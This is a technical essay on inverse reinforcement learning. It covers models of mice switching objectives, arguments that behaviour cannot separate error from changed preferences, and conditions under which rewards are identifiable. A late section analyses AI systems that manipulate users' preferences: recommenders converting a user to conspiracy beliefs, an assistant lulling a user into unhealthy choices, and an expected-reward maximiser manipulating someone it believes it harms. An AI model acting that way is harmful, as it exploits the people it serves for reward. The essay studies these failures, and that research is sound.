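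Ke and colleagues also compared SWIRL with two habit models, in which each hidden regime has its own probabilities for the next syllable, with no reward behind them. Every version of SWIRL scored higher than both. But in this set-up, a reward of r(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) reproduces any set of habits exactly, so within a regime SWIRL can't represent any behaviour that a habit model can't. SWIRL's higher scores must come from how Ke and colleagues fitted the models, and don't show that the mice were pursuing rewards.

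### A network that tracks the history

A memory of two locations can't represent a mouse that gradually tires or gives up after repeated failures. Extending the memory in SWIRL soon requires a lot of computation, because two locations in this maze already give 127² = 16,129 combinations. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network. At each step, the network updates a summary of the history and gives a probability for each objective. The model, PRISM, still uses EM, but given the network's output, it can calculate the weights for each step separately.

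They applied PRISM to the same 238 stretches of labyrinth behaviour and to recordings of people moving objects with remote-controlled robot arms. The scores below are average log-likelihoods per step on held-out data, and values closer to zero are better.

| Number of objectives | Mouse labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
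| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

If these are natural logarithms, going from one objective to three raises the typical probability of the mouse's actual move from 42% to 52%. SWIRL scored −0.73 in the same comparison. Sheng and colleagues chose three objectives, which again correspond to water, home and exploration. They argue that the task has only two obvious targets besides exploration and that the scores level off from four objectives onward. The gains get smaller, but the score is still rising at six objectives, so held-out likelihood alone doesn't support choosing three.

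PRISM's advantage may also be partly an artefact. In these experiments, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step. If Sheng and colleagues used the same input for held-out scoring, the network could use the action to select whichever objective explains it best. For example, suppose a commuter chooses between roads A and B by tossing a coin, and a model has two objectives, one that favours A 88% of the time and one that favours B 88% of the time. No one can predict his choice with better than 50% accuracy, but a network whose input includes that day's choice can select the matching objective and score 88%. Adding objectives makes this easier. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid changes of objective, which should limit the problem, but they used no such penalty for the robot arm. SWIRL's likelihood doesn't have this flaw, so the gap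 between −0.65 and −0.73 may overstate PRISM's advantage.

The robot results also show why recognisable segments are weak evidence of a changed objective. With four objectives, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling or making small adjustments. Sheng and colleagues take this as a sign that switching between goals is widespread. But someone who reaches for a pot, picks it up and puts it on the stove presumably wanted it there throughout. The segments are steps in a plan, and a fixed reward can produce them if the state includes whether the gripper is holding anything.

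### Crickets and a cued labyrinth

Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, use one framework to model both switching between objectives and gradual drift. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial. For mice learning to use cues in a labyrinth, they inferred rewards that changed gradually during training. Their models predicted held-out actions in both datasets and generated long sequences of behaviour that resembled the animals' performance. The abstract doesn't give the number of objectives or a score for a model with a fixed reward.

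The hunting result raises the same question as the robot arm. A mouse that approaches a cricket and then seizes it may have wanted to eat it the whole time. To support the claim that the mouse's objective changed, an observer would need to see it behave differently when the cricket was in the same position and moving in the same way.

The cued labyrinth is harder to interpret because the mice were learning. A model that fits a new reward at each stage of training would show the reward changing even if a mouse had only learned which places lead to water. *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* divides trial-to-trial changes in an animal's policy into a learning component and a noise component. Fitting a model like this to the mice in the cued labyrinth, and comparing its predictions with those of a drifting-reward model, would test whether learning explains their behaviour better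 than a changing objective does.

### Would thirst, learning or noise fit as well?

Better prediction than a fixed reward shows that something relevant varies over time and is missing from the baseline. It could be the objective, but it could also be part of the state, the animal's knowledge or its level of noise. The studies that used a fixed reward as their main rival tested few of these alternatives:

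| Study | Thirst or memory with a fixed reward | Learning | Noise that varies over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| Labyrinth, drifting weights | Not compared | Excluded most early runs | Compared in effect |
| Labyrinth, SWIRL | Not compared | Assumed complete | Not compared |
| Labyrinth, PRISM | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |

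Thirst is the most obvious omission. Ke and colleagues explain that a mouse's location might predict a switch because the mouse is less thirsty just after drinking and may be thirsty again by the time it has wandered far away, which is a reason to include thirst in the state. Even a mouse that stayed equally thirsty should leave the port after drinking, because the port gives no more water for up to 90 seconds. The fixed-reward baseline in their labyrinth experiment includes neither the time since the last drink nor the previous location. Versions of SWIRL with a memory of three or four locations predicted better still, although they assigned nearly the same objectives. Much of the remaining variation therefore seems to depend on history, and some of the improvement from switching might disappear if a single reward could also depend on history.

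Experiments with a known objective show that a thirsty mouse can change its behaviour while its objective stays the same. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (2026) analyses mice choosing between two ports, one with an 80% chance of giving water and the other with a 20% chance. After each trial, these probabilities have a 2% chance of swapping. A mouse should move to the other port when enough unrewarded trials suggest a swap, and the paper models this with a small set of internal memory states. The mouse's objective is always water, but an observer who recorded only the choices, without the outcomes, might fit them very well with two alternating objectives.

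A hidden regime can also be a strategy for pursuing the same objective. *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning* studies 21 mice in a similar task where one side always gave a reward and the other never did, until the sides swapped. Even after up to 30 sessions of training, the mice performed below the optimum. The paper attributes this to mixtures of strategies for obtaining the same reward.

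Learning is less of a problem for the drift model in the original labyrinth, because Ashwood and colleagues' selection of runs left out roughly the first 25 for each mouse. Ke and colleagues instead assume that the mice acted optimally for their current objective, because they were taking the best route to water within the first hour. This is reasonable for that route, which the mice learned after about ten rewards. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice learned in sudden steps, from which a model with discrete switches could wrongly infer new objectives. The mice also spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring, and kept exploring long after they had mastered the route, so they may still have been learning about the rest of the maze.

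Ashwood and colleagues compared models with one and two reward maps, which also helps test whether noise explains the changes in behaviour, though they didn't present it that way. With one map, the reward is r_t(s) = α_t u(s). As long as α_t stays positive, changing it is equivalent to changing β, so the one-map model describes a fixed reward pursued with varying amounts of noise. The two-map model predicted held-out runs better for both groups of mice, which is evidence against a fixed objective with only the amount of noise changing over time. The result doesn't rule out noise that varies between places as well as over time.

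Noise may still account for part of the exploration objective. In PRISM's solution, the exploration policy has no dominant target and favours its best actions less strongly than the water and home policies do. Almost random movement would look much the same. However, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice's turns depended on their previous moves in a way that helped them search the maze efficiently, and that this pattern, which random wandering wouldn't produce, was very similar from mouse to mouse. Their best models still left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, more than the 1 bit in a coin toss, so there is plenty of unexplained variation that an extra objective could fit.

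An observer can also turn a change of policy into a change of reward by calculation alone. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, let the policy vary across tasks or over time, obtain its action values, and then recover a reward by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next:

$$r_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V_t(s').$$

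If a mouse turns left more often because it has learned something, Q_t changes and the calculated reward usually changes with it. The formula assumes that the agent acts on its present reward and that it treats that reward as permanent, so the formula can't be used to test either assumption.

Brain measurements could provide independent evidence that an objective has changed, as measurements of thirst could for drinking. In the arena experiment, Ke and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with dopamine levels recorded while the mice moved, and found correlations from 0.04 to 0.48 across the five objectives. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses 159 sequences from the same dataset without switching between objectives. It treats the reward for each transition as a random draw from a distribution that doesn't change over time, and finds a correlation of around 0.3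 between average inferred rewards and dopamine. The two analyses prepared the data differently, so their correlations aren't directly comparable, but inferred rewards can correlate with dopamine even when the model doesn't include a changing objective.

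## Why behaviour alone cannot decide between error and change

The studies of mice left thirst, learning and varying noise largely untested, and better comparisons would narrow the possible explanations. But three arguments show that even a perfect record of a commuter's behaviour, with the exact probability of each choice in each situation, wouldn't let an observer tell whether she had erred or changed her objective.

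### A new reward at every step

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. The reward function may differ from one step to the next.
2. Nothing limits how it may differ.
3. An action is an error only if it falls short by the reward function that the agent has when it acts.

Take any record of actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and suppose that the reward at step t is

$$r_t(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

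The most an agent can collect is 1 at every step. An agent that expects r_t to last forever can achieve this by taking a_t now and repeating it, if a_t is available everywhere. An agent that foresees all the changes can achieve it by taking the recorded actions. In both cases the shortfall is zero at every step, so the agent never errs. The alternator, for example, wanted A on the first morning and B on the second, and he chose what he wanted all twenty times.

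If the reward can change each morning, the observer can count any of the commuter's choices as mistakes. To count a choice as a mistake, the observer assigns that morning's reward of 1 to the road the commuter didn't take. Twenty choices can be sorted into mistakes and successes in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and some sequence of rewards fits each of them.

This freedom weakens prediction, because the first twenty rewards imply nothing about the twenty-first. If the observer thinks that each morning's reward is equally likely to favour either road, every possible record of twenty mornings has a probability of about one in a million, exactly as it would if the alternator chose by tossing a coin. A model in which he has twenty definite wants therefore predicts his behaviour no better than one in which he has no preference, and far worse than the rule "take the other road each morning".

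The models of changing objectives described earlier avoid this by dropping the second premise. Behaviour can be evidence against a changing objective only given an assumption about how objectives change.

### One formula with two readings

The match between free rewards and coin tosses is a special case of a result that also applies when the agent has a lasting preference. Suppose an agent gets a steady utility u(a) from action a, plus a passing shock ε(a), and always picks the action with the largest total. Suppose also that the shocks are independent across actions and occasions, and that each follows a Gumbel distribution with P(ε(a) < x) = exp(−e^(−βx)).

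If the shock to action a is x, the agent picks a when the shock to every other action b is below u(a) − u(b) + x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

$$P(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta e^{-\beta x} \exp\!\big(-e^{-\beta x}\big) \prod_{b \neq a} \exp\!\big(-e^{-\beta(u(a)-u(b)+x)}\big)\, dx.$$

Let S be the sum of e^(−β(u(a)−u(b))) over all actions b, including a itself, which contributes 1. The exponentials then combine into exp(−S e^(−βx)), and substituting y = e^(−βx) leaves

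$$P(a) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Sy}\, dy = \frac{1}{S} = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}}.$$

This is exactly the Boltzmann rule used earlier to model error. With a utility gap of 1 and β = 1, the agent picks the action with the higher steady utility 73% of the time, whether its choices vary because of error or because its objective changes.

Economists treat the shock as part of the agent's reward. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent sees this part and the observer doesn't, so the agent's choice is always optimal. Many machine learning researchers attribute the same choice probabilities to noisy mistakes in pursuing a fixed reward. By the definitions used here, a shock to the reward is an objective change that lasts one step. Choice frequencies therefore can't distinguish such changes from mistakes. The order of the choices doesn't help either, because both the shocks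 and the mistakes are independent from one occasion to the next.

The two readings lead to opposite advice. Suppose that road A has a steady utility of 1 and road B has 0, that β = 1, and that the shocks average zero. A self-driving car could leave the choice to the commuter each morning or always take A:

| Reading of the shocks | Average reward if she chooses | Average reward if the car always takes A |
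|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0.73 | 1 |
| Passing wants | 1.31 | 1 |

If the shocks are mistakes, she gets the 1 only on the 73% of mornings when she takes A, so the car helps her by taking over. If they are wants, her average reward is ln(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 1.31, because she takes B only on mornings when she would enjoy it more. Each shock could also be part want and part mistake. She is better off choosing for herself if the want share is above about 46%, but her choices are the same whatever the share is.

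With several steps, the readings can predict different behaviour, because an agent that expects passing wants will value having options. Suppose one road leads to a second fork with two equally good routes, while another leads to a single route that is just as good. In Rawat and Rust's model, having two routes adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the value of the second fork when β = 1. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 0.62 at the first fork, so the agent heads for the second fork 65% of the time. An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule because it makes errors, but plans as if it will never err, does so 50% of the time. The observer can use this difference only if they know that the two roads are equally pleasant. Otherwise, an erring agent that likes the road to the second fork better by 0.62 fits the 65% just as well.

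Rawat and Rust call the assumption that the shocks are independent restrictive, and say that economists make it to simplify computation. Shocks that last for several mornings would produce runs of the same choice, which an observer could detect. However, habits and lasting misconceptions also produce runs, so the observer could tell from a run that something persists, but not whether it is a want or a mistake.

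### A policy doesn't determine a planner and a reward

Both arguments so far rely on a particular form of reward or noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) avoid both assumptions in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1 and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. They suppose that the observer knows the person's policy π and how the world works, so further observation would add nothing. A pair fits the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

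A planner maps a reward function to a policy. If any planner is possible, then a policy π alone rules out no reward function, because the planner that maps every reward function to π fits all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three such pairs that fit any policy, which they call degenerate. For a commuter who always takes A, they amount to the following:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
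|---|---|---|
| Produces this policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and takes A regardless |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy picks, 0 for others | She wants A and never errs |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy picks, 0 for others | She wants B and errs every time |

The planner in the second row considers only immediate reward, but with this reward it is also fully rational, because no policy can do better than collecting 1 at every step.

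Watching her in more environments doesn't necessarily help. For an optimal agent, varied environments can narrow the reward down to its units, as Amin and Singh showed. A planner that is free to be flawed can be just as flawed in the new environments. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

and this is undefined until the observer says how likely each planner is.

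Pairs that fit equally well can still predict different behaviour in a changed world. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward ln π(a|s) fits any noisy policy perfectly when β = 1. Under this reward, an agent with Gumbel shocks values every state at zero, so it should keep the same habits even if road A starts leading somewhere else. The commuter presumably would change hers, which would count against that pair, but the same reward with a different planner could explain the change.

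A system that acts on a wrong pair can do great harm. Its regret is the best total reward available minus the total it obtains, both measured by the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. At the fork, a car that always takes A loses 2 a morning if A is really worth −1 and B is worth 1. A car that tosses a coin loses at most 1 a morning on average, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. This is a worst case over all reward functions, so it doesn't imply that a typical inference goes this badly wrong.

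*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the theorem in terms of information, saying that the planner and reward together contain strictly more information than the policy. It adds that the reward can be deduced from the planner and the policy. This is true only if the planner turns different rewards into different policies. Knowing that someone ignores her reward reveals nothing about it, and in the earlier gym example, two very different rewards were still possible even with a fully specified planner.

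### The same theorem when behaviour changes

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns one fixed policy. They don't extend it to changing behaviour, but the extension can be inferred in one step, by applying the theorem separately at each time t. A planner p_t and reward R_t fit the policy π_t if p_t(R_t) = π_t. For any sequence of policies and any sequence of rewards, some sequence of planners therefore fits. An observer can keep the reward fixed and attribute every change in behaviour to the planner. If a single planner can produce all the policies from suitable rewards, the observer can instead keep that planner fixed and attribute every change to the reward.

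The switcher gives an especially clean case. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner, −p, by

$$(-p)(R) = p(-R).$$

Let p be a competent planner and R a reward that favours A. For ten mornings, her policy p(R) takes her along A. If her objective then reverses, her policy becomes p(−R), and if her planner reverses instead, it becomes (−p)(R). These are the same policy, because −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so no observation of her choices, at this fork or anywhere else, could show which reversal occurred.

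A misleading sign that swaps the names of two roads can make a commuter reliably choose the worse one at that fork, even though a planner that always picks the worst action would be a bizarre model of a person. The observer could check whether her behaviour also changed at other forks, but this helps only if we assume that a misled commuter would still choose well there.

### Whether simplicity can decide

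Physicists don't worry that some perverse theory will always fit their data, because they prefer simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether we could find the right pair of planner and reward by preferring simple pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Their argument that simplicity can't decide starts from the fact that any pair that fits also generates the policy, when p is applied to R. The shortest description of the pair is therefore at most slightly shorter than that of the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a few instructions to the policy, such as "and the reward is zero". In any programming language that can express these instructions briefly, the degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions,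 so it barely changes the length. Simplicity therefore can't do much to separate a sensible account of a person from one in which she wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Including the program's running time in the measure doesn't remove the problem.

This leaves open whether the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give arguments but no proof. A sensible pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which answer to a choice problem was rational after hearing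 an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible pair contains information about whoever is judging as well as the person judged.

These points show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. If people act by planning towards goals, the shortest program for their behaviour may compute those goals along the way. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, since they would have to contain it. All the proven results are compatible with this possibility. It also seems possible that nothing in the brain divides neatly into a planner and a reward, in which case the shortest program might not include a sensible pair.

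"About as simple" also allows for a constant difference in complexity. A common simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits makes one pair 1,024 times as probable as another. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer raised a related objection to the submitted version, that the constant could be large and that the number of pairs that count as simple grows exponentially with it. After reading the reply, the same reviewer found the case for the sensible pair's extra complexity convincing. But even a large constant does little to identify the right pair, because the choice of programming language affects which pair gets the advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

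*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, argues that two accounts of what someone wants can predict identical behaviour and still lead to very different results when an AI system acts on them. It contrasts this with a choice between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour either theory over the other, but an engineer would build the same bridge with both. The discussion below the post gives two accounts of preferences that can both fit what people do. One holds that a coffee drinker doesn't really want coffee and drinks it because of some limitation or mistake. The other holds that people really want heroin, since they would seek it after trying it, and that not trying it is their mistake.

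### Objections from everyday success and richer evidence

People routinely infer each other's goals, and often agree. In the experiments with lettered blocks, viewers recognised that an agent building "paer" was trying to spell "pear". Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they couldn't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. They call such assumptions normative. Shared assumptions explain how people can agree about an agent's mistakes even though behaviour alone can't identify them, but this agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct.

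Another objection is that IRL works well enough in practice. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper had no evidence from people doing a task, and noted that existing methods perform well even though they aren't guaranteed to find the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the methods do well on many well-specified problems. That is enough for imitating a person, but a system that has to do better than the person must decide which parts of the person's behaviour not to copy.

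If the observer asks the switcher why she took B and she says it was a mistake, her answer is also behaviour, since a complete policy includes her answers to questions. A flawed planner can produce a false answer, and people sometimes excuse a choice they wanted to make. It is reasonable to treat her words as better evidence than her driving, but this is another assumption about when she errs.

Looking inside the agent means using evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is rational under either explanation.

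If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she made an error or had a different objective. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Even then, the observer has to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains have no such labels, so a researcher who treats a dopamine signal as reward makes a similar assumption. But independent evidence can support that assumption, which makes it easier to check than an unsupported guess about the planner.

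### What an assumption has to state

An assumption that separates error from change has to limit both. If it limits only the reward, a flexible planner can explain anything, and if it limits only the planner, a flexible reward can. Here is what some natural candidates would commit the observer to in the switcher's case:

| Assumption | What it states about error | What it states about change | The switcher |
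|---|---|---|---|
| Her reward is fixed | Her planning, knowledge or care can vary | Her objective never changes | Erred in one of the two periods, or learned |
| Her planner is fixed and competent | Errors are equally likely on any morning and seldom costly | Lasting changes in behaviour come from the reward | Changed her mind |
| Wants last and slips don't | Each error is independent of the last | A new objective lasts for many steps | Changed her mind once |
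| Her later verdict is reliable | An error is a choice she later calls a mistake | A change is one she later endorses | Depends on what she says |

For the alternator, the assumption that wants last and slips don't gives a different answer: he has no strong preference and chooses almost at random. None of these assumptions follows from the twenty choices. Some have testable consequences once the observer accepts the others. For instance, if errors are independent, they shouldn't come in runs. (The next section covers which restrictions are strong enough to leave a single answer.)

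### When the observer can change the objective

An AI system that acts on its inferences, rather than only observing, can also affect what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The same request could be a lapse, in which case the assistant should refuse, or a change of mind, in which case it should probably help.

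Now suppose training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up content with fast food. Her contentment looks like evidence that the assistant served her well, although the assistant helped produce it.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function R_θ depend on the person's cognitive state θ, and let the AI's actions affect how θ changes. One possible aim for the AI is to maximise the reward that the person assigns to each moment at the time:

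$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this, because each click reflects the user's state when clicking. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system gains by converting him. They also prove that, in a class of simple worlds with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other, this aim always favours influence over a long enough period if the person's average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be before it.

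Sticking to the person's initial reward avoids converting Bob, but if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep feeding them to him and would draw him back in if he stopped believing. Sticking to the initial reward can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that kept optimising for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

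Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims, including the person's final reward, the rewards the person would have had without the AI, and a reward function chosen in advance as the correct one. Each aim either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system can do little. An aim that looks only one step ahead, for example, still rewards clickbait. The most cautious aim lets the system act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition. These are toy examples with known rewards, so they can show that each aim can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

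Armstrong and Mindermann show how uncertainty about how to interpret someone's behaviour could encourage a system to influence her. Suppose that a system can manipulate a person into pursuing a new goal. Her later behaviour would then fit two explanations. In the first, her reward has changed and she pursues it rationally. In the second, her reward is unchanged and the system has taken over her planner. Suppose the system gives the first explanation a probability of only 5%. If it leaves her alone, she gets a reward of 10 under either explanation. If it manipulates her into a goal that is very easy to satisfy, she gets 100 under the first and 8 under the second. The expected reward from manipulation is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, which is more than 10, so a system that maximises expected reward will manipulate her even though it is 95% sure that this harms her.

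The distinction between error and change matters for Bob too, but θ doesn't capture it. Carroll and colleagues define a cognitive state to include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. If the conspiracy theories gave Bob a new taste, his objective has changed. If they convinced him of something false, he may be pursuing his old objective with bad information, and correcting the belief could serve him better than showing him more of the content. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. To tell such stories apart, a system would need to know how Bob came to want the content, which it can't learn from his clicks alone.

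## Assumptions about time that make the inference well posed

The simplest way to limit what error can explain is to fix the planner completely, by assuming that the agent always plans competently and that its noise follows a Boltzmann-type rule with a known, constant β. Any change in behaviour that the agent's circumstances don't explain must then come from a change in its reward. The observer still has to decide how freely the reward may vary over time, and some choices leave far more ambiguity than others.

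### The part of the reward that a policy doesn't reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, which makes it behave like the economists' agent with Gumbel shocks. It follows the Boltzmann rule, using action values that already include its future bonuses:

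$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a) - v(s)]\big), \qquad v(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here v(s) is the value to the agent of being in state s. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = v(s) + (1/β) ln π(a|s). But Q(s,a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

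The observer knows everything on the right except v, and Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function at all. To see why, pick any number v(s) for each state and calculate r from the formula. For an agent with this reward, r(s,a) plus the discounted value of the next state is v(s) + (1/β) ln π(a|s). Putting this in place of Q in the definition of v gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta v(s)} = v(s),$$

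because the probabilities sum to 1. The numbers that the observer picked are therefore the agent's values, and with γ below 1 no other values are possible. An agent with this reward would follow exactly the observed policy. (The ordinary Boltzmann agent, which ignores its own future noise, needs a slightly different formula that also leaves one free number per state.)

Suppose roads A and B end in different districts, β = 2 and γ = 0.9, and a commuter takes B 88% of the time. Her action value for B is then higher by 1. If she values the two districts equally, she likes the drive on B better by 1. If being in B's district is worth 2 more to her, the formula gives r(B) − r(A) = 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so she likes the drive on B less but takes it to get to that district. The two rewards predict the same behaviour unless something changes. If the council reroutes B to end in the same district as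 A, she should still take B 88% of the time under the first reward, but only 17% under the second.

At the original fork, v cancels out of the comparison because both roads lead back to the same place, but in a larger world it doesn't. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. On a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, this leaves 25 of the 125 reward numbers undetermined. Changing v amounts to the shaping described earlier, so all these rewards rank policies the same way as long as the world stays the same. Cao and colleagues point out that v is implicitly constant in many maximum-entropy IRL methods, which amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead.

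### A fixed reward and a known end date

If a task has no end date, an agent with a fixed reward follows a time-invariant policy, and the formula gives a fixed reward for every such policy. Assuming that the reward is fixed therefore removes none of the ambiguity. If the end date is known, the policy depends on the time left, as it did for the traveller at the station, and how it changes is further evidence about the reward.

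Over T steps, the formula becomes

$$r_t(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_t(a\mid s) + v_t(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s').$$

The observer knows the value of each state after the last step (often zero) but can choose all the earlier values. If the reward can change freely over time, the policies therefore leave one number per state undetermined at every step. For the 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps, the reward consists of 6,250 numbers and the policies provide 5,000 constraints, which leaves 1,250 numbers undetermined. A reward that stays fixed over time consists of only 125 numbers, which must satisfy all 5,000 constraints.

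Suppose a tourist has two evenings left in a town with a harbour and an old quarter. Each evening she starts in one of them and either stays or moves to the other, again with β = 2 and γ = 0.9. On her last evening, it doesn't matter where she ends up. If she starts that evening at the harbour, she is equally likely to stay or move, so the two actions have the same immediate reward. On the evening before, she stays at the harbour 86% of the time.

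If her reward is fixed, the difference can only come from where she will be the next evening. The log-odds of staying have risen from 0 to 1.8, and this rise must equal βγ times the difference in value between the two places. Starting her last evening at the harbour is therefore worth 1 more to her than starting it in the old quarter. If her reward can vary, she may instead value the places equally and have had a reward for staying that was 0.9 higher on the first evening.

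Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that a fixed reward can be identifiable in this way when chance plays no part in the agent's moves. Cao and colleagues extended the result to worlds with chance and to any known final reward. They require two conditions:

- From its starting state, the agent can reach every state in time for its last decision.
- Its possible sequences of actions differ enough in how much time they lead it to spend in each state.

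The second condition comes from a set of linear equations. The policy at the last step fixes the reward except for one number per state. For any sequence of actions, the formula gives the value of the starting state as a weighted sum of these n numbers plus known terms, where each weight is the agent's expected discounted time in a state. The starting state has the same value whichever sequence the observer uses, so each sequence supplies an equation. If n of the sets of weights are linearly independent, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

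A commuter who goes back and forth between home and work fails the first condition. She picks a road each time, but every step takes her to the other place. With γ = 0.9, the observer can add 9 to all her rewards at home and subtract 10 from all her rewards at work. Each extra 9 cancels against 0.9 × 10 one step later, so her behaviour stays the same. The observer can find out which road she prefers in each direction, but not whether she would rather be at home than at work, because she can't choose to spend more time at either.

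Letting the agent stay in its starting state for a step would solve this. If its moves are also deterministic, the observer needs only one step more than it takes to reach the farthest state. On a 5 × 5 grid with a start in the corner, that is nine steps.

Cao and colleagues also give an example with three places, which can show how the second condition fails. From X the agent can go to Y or Z, from Y only to X, and from Z only to Y. Over four steps without discounting, its possible routes are XYXY, XYXZ and XZYX. They end in three different places, so the first condition holds. But the last two spend the same time in each place, which leaves only two independent equations for three unknowns. Over five steps, a third independent equation appears and the reward is identifiable. (Cao and colleagues' general bound guarantees this only from seven steps.)

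Assuming a fixed reward can also make the answer very sensitive to mistakes about the world, as *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) shows for optimal agents. Suppose someone has two shifts left and picks desk A for the first. If her second shift is at the same office, she will pick desk B. Her chance of staying at this office for the second shift is 51% after a shift at desk A and 50% after a shift at desk B.

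Her plan for the last shift shows that B is at least as good as A. If her reward is fixed, she can only have picked A for the first shift because it gives her a better chance of staying, so she likes this office at least as much as the other one. But if the true chance after desk A is 49%, two percentage points lower than assumed, the same reasoning shows that she likes the other office at least as much. Metelli and colleagues prove that, with rewards between −1 and 1, an arbitrarily small error of this kind can leave a reward that fits the behaviour under the true probabilities at least 0.25 away from every reward that fits it under the estimated ones. When the reward may vary from step to step, small errors have only small effects.

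### When no fixed reward fits

Since 125 numbers have to fit 5,000, most sequences of policies fit no fixed reward. The observer can therefore refute the assumption that the reward is fixed, but could not refute the assumption that it varies freely. At the commuters' fork, a fixed reward and a constant β imply the same probabilities every morning, whatever the end date. If a commuter takes A with probability 88% for ten mornings and 12% for the next ten, no fixed reward fits, because at β = 2 her preference for A goes from 1 to −1.

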